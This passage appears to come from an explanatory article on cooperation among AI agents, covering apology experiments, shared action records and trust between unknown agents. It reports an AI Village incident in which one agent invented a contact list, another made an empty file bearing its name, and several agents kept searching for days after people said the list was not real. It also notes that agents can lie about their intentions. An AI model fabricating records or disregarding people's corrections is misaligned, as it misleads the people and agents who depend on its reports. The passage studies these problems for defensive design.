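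In a second experiment in *From Apology to Action*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents returned to mutual cooperation after apologies with compensation, while Claude and Mistral agents did not. The experiment ended after the next move, and the compensation did not affect any later payoff, so the results show how models respond to an offer of compensation but not whether compensation deters cheating.

A shared record of events addresses disputes about who defected first and, in theory, lets contrite agents recover from misreadings. There is some human evidence too, since people in Rand and colleagues' experiment cooperated much more when they could see what their partner had intended. But an agent can lie about its intentions. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, but note that a signature does not prove that an action happened.

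Agents can also read the same record differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent reads the delivery date 03-07-2026 as 7 March and a supplier's agent reads it as 3 July. The buyer would see a broken promise in March, nearly four months before the supplier thought the order was due. A shared record therefore needs shared definitions and a procedure for settling disputes.

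A false entry can do more damage in a shared record than in a private one. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. If the false entry had reported a defection, every agent that read it might have punished the supposed offender. Labelling each entry with its author and evidence would make such errors easier to catch.

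On the open internet, nobody can require strangers to keep a common record. Reid and colleagues warn that agents there can no longer tell poor coordination from an attack, and they advise developers to treat every unknown agent as untrusted and limit what it can affect. Such limits can also make misfires rarer. In the earlier example with a tit-for-tat partner, the agent should punish once the chance of a cheat exceeds 75%. If tighter access limits reduce the loss to a cheat from 10 points to 2, that threshold rises to about 94%, so the agent can wait for better evidence.
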